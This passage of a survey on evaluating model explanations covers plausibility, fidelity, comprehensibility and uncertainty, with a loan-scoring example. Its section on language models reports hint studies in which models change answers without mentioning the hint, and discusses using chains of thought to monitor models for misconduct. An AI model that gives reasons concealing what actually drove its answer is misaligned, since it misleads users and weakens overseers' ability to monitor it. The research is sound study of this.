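An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, which none of the fidelity tests described so far measures. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that confusing plausibility with fidelity is dangerous. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but wrong about the model, the judge may rely on reasoning the model never used.

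Readers can only compare an explanation with their own idea of a good reason, so their approval is not evidence of fidelity. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who understood the model well enough to check its explanations would not need them. A researcher who knows the loan formula can check explanations of it, but by calculation rather than by how reasonable they sound.

An explanation can also help users make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the meaningful highlights and make better decisions, even though they had nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) treats this practical benefit as a third quality, utility.

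### Matching the evidence people would choose

Researchers often score an explanation by how well it matches the evidence people highlighted for the same case. Suppose credit officers mark the entries they think justify refusing the loan applicant, and all of them choose delinquency and inquiries. The explanation "delinquency and inquiries" then gets a perfect score.

Now suppose a second lender uses a different model:

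score = 9.5 × (short history × high utilisation)

This model also gives the applicant 9.5, but it ignores delinquency and inquiries. The rationale "delinquency and inquiries" still gets a perfect score, while the true one, "short history and high utilisation", gets zero. The match depends only on the rationale and the officers' choices, so it provides no information about either model. It also penalises faithful explanations of mistakes, since an explanation should name the bad reason when a model is wrong because of one.

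Agreement with a human explanation is an imperfect measure even of plausibility. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) note in *From Plausible to Actionable* that people often justify the same decision differently, especially in subjective tasks such as identifying hate speech, so a single human explanation is a poor standard. Plausibility ratings also depend on who gives them. A layperson may accept a medical explanation full of technical terms, while a doctor would spot an error in it.

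### Models that write their own reasons

The gap between plausibility and fidelity matters most for large language models, which are neural networks trained to continue text. They can answer a question and write fluent reasons for the answer. Reasons written before the answer are called a chain of thought, and those written afterwards are called a post-hoc explanation. Reasoning models are language models trained to write a long chain of thought.

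Many researchers treat the reasoning a language model writes as a view into the model. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (Barez et al., 2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought regarded them as a way to interpret the model. Herrewijnen and colleagues call such explanations highly plausible but questionably faithful, and cite studies in which people often found them persuasive even when the answer was wrong. A model writes these explanations by the same process as its answers, with no separate record of how it reached an answer.

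Tests that remove parts of the input work poorly on language models. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a model may still label a film review as positive after a researcher deletes every word expressing an opinion, because it relies on what it learned in training. Researchers therefore usually add something to the input instead.

### The hint test

The standard test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
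2. Add a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option B.
3. Ask again, and keep the case only if the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the model's stated reasons mention the hint.

The result is a rate:

mention rate = switched answers whose reasons mention the hint ÷ all switched answers

The switch is evidence that the hint mattered, so the researcher doesn't need to look inside the network. It is not quite proof, because language models can answer the same question differently from one run to the next.

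Turpin, Michael and colleagues published the best-known early result in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). As Young (2026) describes in *Lie to Me*, they added biasing features to prompts for hard reasoning tasks. In some prompts the answer positions followed a pattern, and in others an authority figure suggested an answer. These features systematically shifted the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them.

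Reasoning models do better. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described the hint's influence in 59% of cases, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested six types of hint and found rates of 39% for DeepSeek-R1 and 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

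Young used the same six types of hint on 12 models and 498 questions. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and the share of these cases in which they mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. This rate had little to do with the number of parameters and more to do with the type of hint. Models mentioned a supposedly stolen answer key in 79.4% of cases, but a claim that they had chosen the same answer before in only 35.5%.

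Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested 11 models and found that they mentioned the hint in only 20.7% of trials. That figure isn't comparable with the others because it includes trials in which the model ignored the hint, and omitting a hint that had no effect doesn't make an explanation unfaithful.

All four studies tested DeepSeek-R1, with very different results.

| Study | Hints | Answers counted | Mention rate for DeepSeek-R1 |
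|---|---|---|---|
| Chua and Evans | Cues suggesting an answer | Switched only | 59% |
| Chen, Benton and colleagues | Six types | Switched only | 39% |
| Mehta | Two types | All | 32% |
| Young | Six types, more explicitly worded | Switched only | 75% |

Young suggests that the more explicit wording, a broader definition of a mention and possible updates to the model explain the gap with Chen, Benton and colleagues. The method of detecting mentions can change the result even when the text is identical. Young first had another language model judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint, and the overall rate was 69.7%. The rate was 82.6% under a second procedure, which counted any text containing certain key phrases as a mention and sent the rest to a panel of three models. Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh of the 12 models under the first procedure and top under the second.

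The result also depends on whether the chain of thought or the final answer counts as the explanation. In a rougher keyword search, Young found mentions of the hints in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

### What omissions and mentions prove

When a hint changes a model's answer but the model's stated reasons don't mention the hint, the explanation has omitted a cause. Researchers disagree about whether this makes the explanation unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that any short text must leave out much of a network's computation, and that an explanation can omit some influences and still be right about those it includes.

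They ran the hint test on three small language models. It classed at least 80% of the chains of thought as unfaithful for every model, dataset and type of hint. They then applied two other tests to the chains that had failed. In the first, they replaced the whole chain with three dots and counted it as faithful if the answer changed, since the model must then have been using it. In the second, they altered the model's parameters to make it unlearn a single reasoning step, and counted the chain as faithful if unlearning any one step changed the answer.

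Many of the chains passed. With one type of hint, 60% of Llama-3.2-3B's chains passed the dots test, and for every dataset and hint, at least half of the testable chains passed the unlearning test. But the two tests gave conflicting results, as fidelity metrics for attributions also do. Gemma-3-4B did relatively well on the dots test and poorly on unlearning, while the Llama models showed the opposite pattern.

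Zaman and Srivastava also asked whether the unmentioned hint affected the answer through the text. They gave the model the original question together with the chain of thought it had written after seeing the hint:

indirect effect = P(hinted answer | original question, hinted chain) − P(hinted answer | original question, original chain)

With the professor hint, this effect differed from zero for every model and dataset, even though the chains did not mention the hint. The text was therefore more than a justification added after the model had settled on its answer. But this is weak evidence that the text is a faithful explanation, because a chain of thought can steer the model towards the hinted answer by giving poor arguments for it, and a reader would still not know where those arguments came from.

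Their other main argument has a similar weakness. When they sampled many chains for each question, the chance that at least one of 16 mentioned the professor rose to almost 90% for Gemma, though it stayed below 50% for the other two models and barely changed for other types of hint. This suggests that some omissions are due to chance or brevity. But a person who receives only one explanation learns nothing from what the other 15 would have contained.

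A mention doesn't prove that the model used the hint, either. The explanation may mention the professor only while rejecting the hint or checking an answer the model has already reached. A refusal letter that listed every entry in the applicant's file would pass any test for omissions, but it would not show which entries affected the decision.

In Mehta's experiment, models told to look for hints and report them did so in every trial that contained one, but they also reported hints in 68.2% of control trials that had none. The true rate of false reports may be lower, because Mehta detected reports by searching for words such as "hint" and "notice", which also occur in a statement that there is no hint. Even so, a report prompted by such instructions is poor evidence about what influenced the answer.

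The evaluation organisation METR makes a more practical defence of chains of thought in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It treats the text as a scratchpad that helps a model remember and plan, and asks whether the text contains enough information for developers to monitor the model, even if incomplete. METR's experiments suggest that it might. This standard is lower than fidelity. It is reasonable for a developer looking for signs of misconduct, but a refused applicant needs the actual reasons. This kind of monitoring also depends on models continuing to write down their reasoning, and the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that recent models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

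### Predicting the model's other answers

Counterfactual simulation, in which people predict the model's output for a changed input, can also test written reasons. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) calls the quality being tested counterfactual simulatability. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. Precision is the share of such expectations that match the model's answers, counting only the questions for which the explanation implies an answer.

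The refusal letter from the loan example gives two reasons, a past late payment and several recent inquiries. Both added points to the score. Suppose the cut-off is 6, as before, and a reader takes the letter to mean that the lender refuses applicants who have both entries and approves the rest. The table shows what happens if one entry in the applicant's file changes. Without the letter, the reader would expect another refusal.

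| Change to the file | New score | Model | Prediction with the letter | Prediction without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer credit history | 5.5 | Approve | Refuse | Refuse |
| Lower utilisation | 5.5 | Approve | Refuse | Refuse |
| No delinquency | 6.5 | Refuse | Approve | Refuse |
| No recent inquiries | 7 | Refuse | Approve | Refuse |

The letter leads to four wrong predictions out of four, while the reader without it gets two right. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure this difference as a share of the possible improvement:

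normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

The letter's gain is (0 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = −1. A letter explaining that the lender refuses people with a short history, high utilisation and at least one of the other two entries would lead to four correct predictions and a gain of 1.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions, with people making the predictions. Precision was about 80%, where guessing would give about 50%, and chains of thought did no better than explanations written after the answer. People's ratings of how plausible each explanation was had almost no correlation with its precision (0.012). Different raters' scores correlated with one another at 0.388, so disagreement between raters doesn't account for this. The result supports Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, since the explanations people rated more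 plausible were no better a guide to the model.

Mayne and colleagues used newer models and a stricter comparison. They asked 18 models to make yes-or-no judgements about cases such as patients with possible heart disease. Five other models then predicted each model's answers for real cases that differed from the originals in at most two features, with and without its explanation. The explanations helped for all 18 models, with gains of 11% to 37%. Hong and Roth, in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), tested human readers as well as models, and Mayne and colleagues describe those results as positive too.

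But about 5% to 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, giving as its reason the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

A gain in prediction also doesn't prove that an explanation describes how the model reached its answer. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The gains fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, from 30–36% to 28–33%. Mayne and colleagues take this difference as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But roughly nine tenths of the gain remained when the explanation came from a model that had no access to the inner workings of the one it was explaining.

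These tests cover simple choices. Free text is harder to predict. As *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) points out, a reader may correctly infer that a news summary will include the key event but cannot predict its exact wording.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied odd behaviour that arose in ordinary use. For example, Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only one of 30, so the names had misled it. The researchers collected thousands of such cases and trained two models to explain their own behaviour in them. The explanations helped weaker models predict the effects of changes to the prompt, but misled stronger models because they contained confident, specific claims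 about those effects that were often wrong.

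## Comprehensibility: whether people understand the explanation

Comprehensibility is how well the intended audience understands an explanation. It depends on the reader as well as the explanation, whereas a researcher can test fidelity without knowing who the reader will be. The analyst who built the loan model understands its formula, but most applicants would struggle with the log-odds and the product of two entries. Even the phrase "several recent inquiries" is clear only to people who work in lending. An applicant may think it means questions they asked the bank.

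Prior knowledge also affects how much a reader can take in. The psychologist George Miller argued in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in working memory. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, give the example of the string CIAFBINSA. A reader who recognises the American agencies CIA, FBI and NSA can remember it as three items instead of nine letters.

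Schneider and Vlachos (2022), in *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts*, try to make explanations comprehensible by translating them into something the reader knows. Each layer of an image classifier turns a picture into numbers that mean nothing to a person. They train a second network to turn these numbers back into a picture, which shows viewers which parts of the original the layer kept. Because this second network adds some blur of its own, they also provide a reference picture from a network trained only to copy images, and viewers can ignore any distortion that appears in both. In their user study, people without expertise could identify some concepts that mattered to the classifier and some that did not.

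### Counting the parts

Most computed measures of comprehensibility ignore the reader and count the parts of the explanation. Subhash and colleagues define complexity as the mental effort an explanation demands, but they find that the formulas for it all come down to some notion of size. For a weighted sum, researchers count the weights that are not zero. For a rule list, they count the rules, the conditions in all the rules together, or the conditions in the longest rule. With a cut-off of 6, two rules reproduce every decision of the loan model:

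- If the file shows a short history, high utilisation and a delinquency, refuse.
- If the file shows a short history, high utilisation and recent inquiries, refuse.

These rules contain six conditions. The delinquency rule from earlier contains only two, so it counts as simpler, although it gives the wrong decision for some applicants.

Counting the non-zero numbers in an attribution treats a contribution of 0.01 the same as one of 4. Bhatt, Weller and Moura, who also proposed the faithfulness correlation, therefore measure how evenly the contributions are spread. In *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020), they convert each contribution φ into a share of the total, ignoring plus and minus signs, and compute the entropy of the shares:

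share p = |φ| ÷ sum of all |φ|

complexity = −sum of p × ln(p)

The result is 0 if one feature has the whole attribution. With four features, it reaches its maximum of 1.39 when all the shares are equal.

| Short history, high utilisation, delinquency, inquiries | Shares | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 3, 2.5 (B-Shap) | 21%, 21%, 32%, 26% | 1.37 |
| 0, 4, 3, 2.5 | 0%, 42%, 32%, 26% | 1.08 |
| 0, 0, 3, 2.5 | 0%, 0%, 55%, 45% | 0.69 |

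The second attribution assigns the whole joint effect to utilisation and still adds up to 9.5. The third leaves out the two smallest B-Shap contributions and has half the entropy of the original. Sun still uses entropy in 2026, arguing that people can process only a limited amount of information at once.

But entropy depends only on each feature's share of the attribution. If the lender replaced "high utilisation" with "RU index in band 4", most applicants wouldn't understand it, yet the entropy would stay at 1.37. Entropy can also disagree with a simple count of features. An attribution with one feature at 80% and twenty others at 1% each has an entropy of 1.10, so it counts as simpler than the B-Shap attribution, which has only four numbers. Subhash and colleagues warn that entropy may not match what people consider complex.

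Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez ask instead how many features a reader can safely ignore. Their effective complexity is the smallest number of top-ranked features that keeps the expected error under a chosen tolerance:

effective complexity = smallest k for which the expected error is below ε when the top k features stay fixed and the others vary

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that the other features can take only the reference applicant's values. The B-Shap ranking puts delinquency first and inquiries second, followed by the two tied entries. Keeping the top one, two, three or four entries gives scores of 3, 5.5, 5.5 and 9.5, so the errors are 6.5, 4, 4 and 0. With a tolerance of 5 points the effective complexity is 2, and with a tolerance of 1 point it is 4. Adding the third entry doesn't change the score because a short history adds nothing without high utilisation. Entropy cannot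 reflect this interaction because it is computed from the attribution alone. However, effective complexity depends on the tolerance the researcher chooses, and a low value doesn't mean that anyone understands the features kept.

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez compare the features to an alphabet and the explanation method to a grammar, and they measure the two separately. In their experiment on the twelfth-century Bible, they sorted each measurement of the handwriting into ranges, such as 0.33 to 0.71. This kept the number of features the same but lowered their mutual information with the original values, a measure of how much one reveals about the other, from 8.80 to 0.92. They regard the ranges as simpler because sorting discards detail. But mutual information does not measure whether a reader knows what a feature called "exploitation" means on a medieval page. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez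 intend their metrics to help narrow down which explanations to test on people, not to replace those tests.

### Timing readers

Narayanan and colleagues tested which ways of enlarging a set of rules make it harder to use. They recruited 600 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each participant read facts about an alien, a set of rules about its tastes and a suggested meal, then judged whether the meal followed from the rules. Nobody has prior knowledge of what aliens like, so participants had to rely on the rules. A second version used symptoms and medicines.

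Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, repeated the experiment with 900 recruits and added two tasks. Participants made the recommendation themselves in one, and said whether a change in the facts would alter the verdict in the other. The table shows how many seconds each change to the rules added to the time taken to answer correctly, with the food version first and the medicine version second.

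| Change to the rules | Narayanan and colleagues | Lage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 and 3.3 | 1.0 and 1.2 |
| One more new concept | 8.4 and 4.6 | 5.9 and 6.0 |
| Defining concepts separately instead of writing them out | 15.3 and 11.8 | 7.9 and 13.0 |
| One more repetition of a term | 2.4 and 2.1 | 0.9 and 1.9 |

New concepts slowed people more than extra lines did, and repeated terms slowed them least. In the later study, the effect of repetition was not statistically significant, and the effect of extra lines was significant in only one of the two versions.

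These changes had much less effect on accuracy, and Lage and colleagues found no significant effect from any of them. Both teams had told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, so harder explanations mostly led to slower answers. Participants did make more mistakes on questions about a change in the facts than when making the recommendation themselves, and in the experiment on length they also took 14 to 21 seconds longer. The same rules can therefore be comprehensible for one purpose and much less so for another.

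Both teams excluded people who failed the practice questions. In the later study, excluding them and a few people who answered very slowly left only 367 of the 900 recruits. Many of those excluded were rushing to get paid, but some may have found the rules incomprehensible, and comprehensibility was what the researchers wanted to measure. The timings therefore come only from people who could already follow such rules.

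Time is also an ambiguous measure, because a slow reader may be confused or careful. In the clinical decision-support experiment in *Fool Me Once?* (2024), participants took 36.0 seconds per case without an explanation and 43.1 seconds with a combined textual and visual one. They spent no longer on incorrect explanations than on correct ones, so the extra time was not a sign that they had noticed errors.

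### Short explanations and clear ones

The cost of separate definitions shows why compactness, the amount of material in an explanation, is a different criterion from comprehensibility. A lender could rewrite the two loan rules like this:

- A file with a short history and high utilisation is "stretched".
- If the file is stretched and shows a delinquency, refuse.
- If the file is stretched and shows recent inquiries, refuse.

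Both versions have six conditions, and each line of the new one is shorter. Narayanan and colleagues had expected such definitions to save time, but participants in both studies were faster when the rules themselves contained the longer wording.

That result may depend on how arbitrary the concepts were. In one of the rule sets, "windy" meant that the alien was coughing or checking the news. A 2016 study by Schmid and colleagues, which Narayanan's team cites, found that people can sometimes make predictions faster when they recognise the intermediate concepts. A term that credit officers already use might therefore help them, even though it would slow down an applicant who had to learn it.

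A very short explanation can be useless. A refusal letter that contains only "reason code 14" has a single part but gives the applicant no useful information. Longer explanations can be clearer. The refusal letter that stated the lender's full rule was a better guide to the lender's decisions than the one with two reasons. Among the studies that Narayanan and colleagues review, Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) found that people sometimes understood larger models better than smaller ones. Kulesza and colleagues (2013) found that explanations of a recommendation system had to be complete, describing the whole system, for people to form an accurate idea of how it worked.

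The best form of explanation also depends on the model and the task. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) tested explanations of two neural networks on 340 people. One network rated wine, and the other sorted mushrooms into edible and poisonous. Some participants saw the weights of a simple sum, some saw rules in a decision tree, and others saw both. Weights helped most with wine, where each property steadily raised or lowered the rating, while rules helped most with mushrooms, where the relationships were less regular. When participants had to work from memory, their accuracy dropped significantly with rules but not with weights. A lender choosing between the two forms would therefore need to know whether credit officers will have the explanation in front of them.

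### Predicting the model and catching its mistakes

Predicting a model's output is a common test of whether people understand it, but people who can do this are not always better at noticing the model's mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested both abilities in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, using four preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants.

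Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. The model used either two features or eight, and participants saw either its full formula or only its predictions. The two-feature formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Every group saw the same test apartments, with the same predicted prices for all but one, so differences between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

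In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who saw the two-feature formula predicted the model's output best. Those who saw the eight-feature formula did worst, behind even those who saw no formula. The eight-feature formula was accurate, but it contained too much information for participants to use.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high. People who had seen the model's formula corrected this mistake less than those who had not. A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result. In the third, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model's, and the difference disappeared. The difference returned in the fourth, except among participants who saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the formula distracted people from the apartment.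 If so, the problem had more to do with when and how people saw the explanation than with the explanation itself.

Asking people to predict a model's output can also be a poor substitute for testing how they work with it. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared the two tasks in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*. They showed people 24 photographs of meals, with explanations from a simulated AI system that judged whether the fat content was above a given level. The system was right 75% of the time. One kind of explanation showed four similar meals, and the other listed the ingredients the system had recognised.

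In the first experiment, the researchers told 183 people the true fat content and asked them to predict the system's answer. This is a proxy task, because real users don't normally need to guess what a system will say. In the second experiment, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them had both the system's recommendation and an explanation.

| Result | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
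|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Proxy task: share preferring this kind | 62% | 38% |
| Real task: share preferring this kind | 37% | 63% |
| Real task: correct answers when the system was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real task: correct answers when the system was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The results of the proxy task did not indicate that similar meals would help people catch the system's errors. People also preferred the similar meals in the proxy task, but not in the real one. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and obtained the same main results. They suggest that people have to study an explanation to predict a system's answer, but can ignore it when making their own decision. In a follow-up study, they asked 11 people to do the real task while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the similar meals, as in the proxy task, perhaps because talking made them concentrate.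 A test that forces people to concentrate may therefore overstate how much they would understand in ordinary use.

Prediction tests still have some value despite the experiment, which compared only two kinds of explanation, both made by hand. People who cannot predict a model even when they try probably don't understand it. But a bank that wants its credit officers to catch errors needs to test whether they do.

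### Feeling that one understands

The easiest way to measure understanding is to ask people whether they understand, but their answers may not reflect how well they can catch a system's errors. In the real task of Buçinca and colleagues, participants rated their understanding about equally for the two kinds of explanation, but they caught far fewer errors when the system listed ingredients. They also trusted the system more with that kind of explanation.

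Ratings can also reflect something other than understanding. Lage and colleagues found that participants preferred explanations that let them answer quickly. These ratings may reflect real ease of use, but they may also reflect pay, since workers on Mechanical Turk earn more per hour when they finish sooner.

In another preregistered study, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared prediction, self-ratings and people's own descriptions of the system's rule. Their 200 participants looked at wavy lines that a simulated AI system sorted into two classes. Each line contained either a peak or a valley that determined its class, among random ups and downs, and a highlighted region showed where to look. For one group, the highlight covered exactly the right place. For the others, it was shifted so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered that place. Participants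 practised on 20 lines with feedback and then predicted the system's answers for another 20.

| Share of the highlight in the right place | Average accuracy | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. People predicted the system clearly less accurately when the highlights were 70% correct than when they were fully correct, but the study could not determine whether lowering correctness to 85% did any harm. With fully correct highlights, average accuracy was 69%, but few people scored close to that. Some predicted the system very well while others stayed close to 50%, although all of them had at least a bachelor's degree and saw the same kind of explanation.

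Some participants made accurate predictions but named the wrong pattern when asked how the system decided. They may have learned the rule without being able to put it into words, or found another cue that happened to work. Prediction and description tasks therefore measure different parts of understanding, and a credit officer who has to justify a refusal to a customer needs both.

Participants who rated the explanations highly were better at predicting the system only in the group that saw fully correct highlights. Outside the laboratory, readers rarely know how correct an explanation is, so they cannot tell whether their sense of understanding is reliable.

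## Certainty and stability: how much confidence an explanation carries

Readers could use an explanation more safely if they knew how far to trust it. Researchers use "certainty" for two things. Model certainty is the model's confidence in its output, which an explanation may or may not report. Explanation uncertainty is how far the explanation itself could be wrong, or could change if recomputed. A model may predict with high confidence that an applicant will default, even though the calculation of which entries mattered is unreliable.

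### The model's confidence

Molnar asks in *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* whether a model is equally certain about two patients who both receive a 4% probability of cancer. Suppose the first estimate rests on 25 similar past patients, one of whom had cancer, and the second on 1,000, of whom 40 did. Two more cancer cases would raise the first estimate to 3 in 27, or 11%, but the second only to 42 in 1,002, or 4.2%. A doctor might order another test for only the first patient, but the 4% figure gives no reason to treat them differently.

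Some methods report how uncertain a predicted probability is. Venn-Abers prediction returns a range of probabilities instead of a single one, and *Well-Calibrated Probabilistic Predictive Maintenance using Venn-Abers* (2023) points out that a wide range means the probability is itself uncertain. Another method trains several models and compares their answers. Five models might give one patient probabilities of 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 9%, which average 4%, and all give another patient close to 4%. The variance of these answers measures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance or noise in the outcomes, and more data of the same kind does not remove it.

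A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. For example, about 4% of the patients given a 4% probability of cancer should have it. But calibration describes groups, so a calibrated model can still give every patient in a group the wrong probability. Suppose 1,000 patients receive 4% and 40 of them have cancer. The rate could be 2% among 900 patients with common histories (18 cases) and 22% among 100 with unusual ones (22 cases).

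Conformal prediction has a similar limit. It measures the model's errors on cases held back from training, then sets intervals wide enough to contain the true answer at a chosen rate, such as 95%. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) explains that this rate is an average over cases from the same population, so it does not hold for each input separately or for inputs outside the range of the held-back cases.

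Molnar links certainty to novelty, an input's distance from the training data, because predictions are more likely to be uncertain where the model has little data. The model's output may not show this uncertainty. In the steady utilisation model, for example, each extra 30 percentage points adds 1 point to the score. If a clerk types 300% instead of 30%, the score is 9.3 instead of 0.3, so the model gives its most confident prediction of default for the file least like its training data.

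Explanations also get worse where data are sparse. In *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026) compared epistemic uncertainty with the quality of explanations on four tabular datasets, using five kinds of model and four explanation methods. Where uncertainty was high, explanations were less faithful and changed more when the input was disturbed. The same was true for images. They propose checking the uncertainty first, which takes roughly 10 to 100 runs of a neural network, compared with 1,000 to 10,000 for a LIME explanation. If it is high, the developer can switch to a more thorough method or withhold the explanation. An American lender cannot withhold its reasons for refusing credit, so it would have to use the more thorough method.

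An explanation that leaves out the model's uncertainty can mislead. LIME, for example, explains a single predicted value, and *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) warns that explaining a very uncertain prediction may create false confidence in it. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, knew of no established way to measure how well explanations convey uncertainty. One test they suggest is whether people can tell from the explanation that a prediction is uncertain.

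A language model can state its confidence in words, such as "I am 90% sure". Such a figure needs the usual calibration check, which is whether about 90% of the answers given with it are correct.

### Sampling error in an attribution

The B-Shap attribution for the refused applicant is exact, because four entries can be added in only 24 orders. Twenty features can be added in more than two billion billion orders, so programs usually sample the orders at random or use another shortcut.

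The loan model shows how much error sampling can cause. High utilisation adds 0 points in half of the orders and 4 in the other half, so its contribution has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. The typical error of an average over n orders is:

standard error = standard deviation ÷ √n

With 25 orders, the standard error is 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4, and the estimated contribution of utilisation falls between 1.2 and 2.8 in about 95% of samples. Recent inquiries add 2.5 in every order, which is inside that interval, so 25 orders are too few to rank the two reliably. Utilisation wrongly ranks higher in about 11% of such samples. With 100 orders, the standard error falls to 0.2, the interval narrows to 1.6–2.4, and the ranking is wrong in fewer than 1% of samples.

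Adding up the contributions does not reveal the error, because they sum to 9.5 in every order and therefore in every sample. In each order, either a short history or high utilisation gets all 4 of the points at stake between them. A sample of 25 orders cannot divide these points equally because 25 is odd, so it always ranks one above the other even though their true contributions are tied.

Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, give a formula for the sample size needed to separate two features at the 5% level:

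orders needed = (1.96 ÷ difference in contributions)² × sum of the two variances

For utilisation and inquiries, this is (1.96 ÷ 0.5)² × (4 + 0), or about 62 orders. A lender cannot simply keep sampling until the difference looks significant, because repeated testing makes a false result more likely. One of Goldwasser and Hooker's algorithms avoids this problem. Whenever it fails to separate two features, it discards their samples and draws new, larger ones.

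They also tested how many places in a ranking can be confirmed when a program uses ordinary sampling. One of their datasets, German Credit, describes 1,000 loan applicants by 20 features. They trained a neural network on it and computed Shapley values for 30 applicants, 50 times each. For more than a quarter of the applicants, they could not confirm even the top feature at the 5% level, and the median number of confirmed places was one. A lender that used such a ranking to list four reasons in order would often have good evidence only for the first.

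### Intervals around explanations

A method can report this error alongside the attribution. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) does this for LIME and for KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that, like LIME, fits a weighted sum to the model's outputs for altered inputs. The paper's versions, BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, calculate a probability distribution for each weight. This distribution gives a 95% credible interval, a range that contains the weight with 95% probability, given the altered inputs tried so far.

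To check the intervals, the researchers computed them from 100 altered inputs and compared them with weights computed from 10,000. Depending on the data, the 95% intervals contained the 10,000-input weight 91.4% to 97.2% of the time for BayesLIME and 87.9% to 98.4% for BayesSHAP. The method can also estimate how many more altered inputs it needs to reach a chosen interval width. For pictures of the handwritten digit 4, this number ranged from 200 to 20,000, so a fixed sample size is larger than necessary for some images and too small for others.

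Slack and colleagues prove that when a weighted sum fits the model badly, the misfit remains however many inputs the method tries, and they measure it separately. In the loan model, the joint term is 4 × (short history × high utilisation). If all four combinations of these entries count equally, the closest weighted sum is 2 × short history + 2 × high utilisation − 1, which is wrong by 1 point for every combination. A very narrow interval around a weight of 2 would therefore be correct about the best weighted sum, but lowering this applicant's utilisation would take 4 points off the score.

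Besides sampled orders and altered inputs, *φ-Table* (2025) lists the background cases that supply replacement values and the fitted model itself as sources of variation. An interval is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which of these sources it covers. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) criticizes existing definitions for mixing variation from the model with variation from the explanation method.

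Two recent methods deal with limited data instead of limited sampling. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same arithmetic as the example of the two patients. Each endpoint of a decision tree holds some past cases, and the share of them with a given outcome becomes the predicted probability. The user chooses how many extra cases with unknown outcomes to add, and the method finds the lowest and highest Shapley values these cases could produce, wherever in the tree they fall. The method keeps the tree's structure fixed, so the interval does not show what would happen if new data produced a different tree.

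*Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) constructs confidence intervals for a feature's global importance, which is the average of its absolute or squared Shapley values over the population. These intervals concern how features relate to the real outcome, not to one lender's model.

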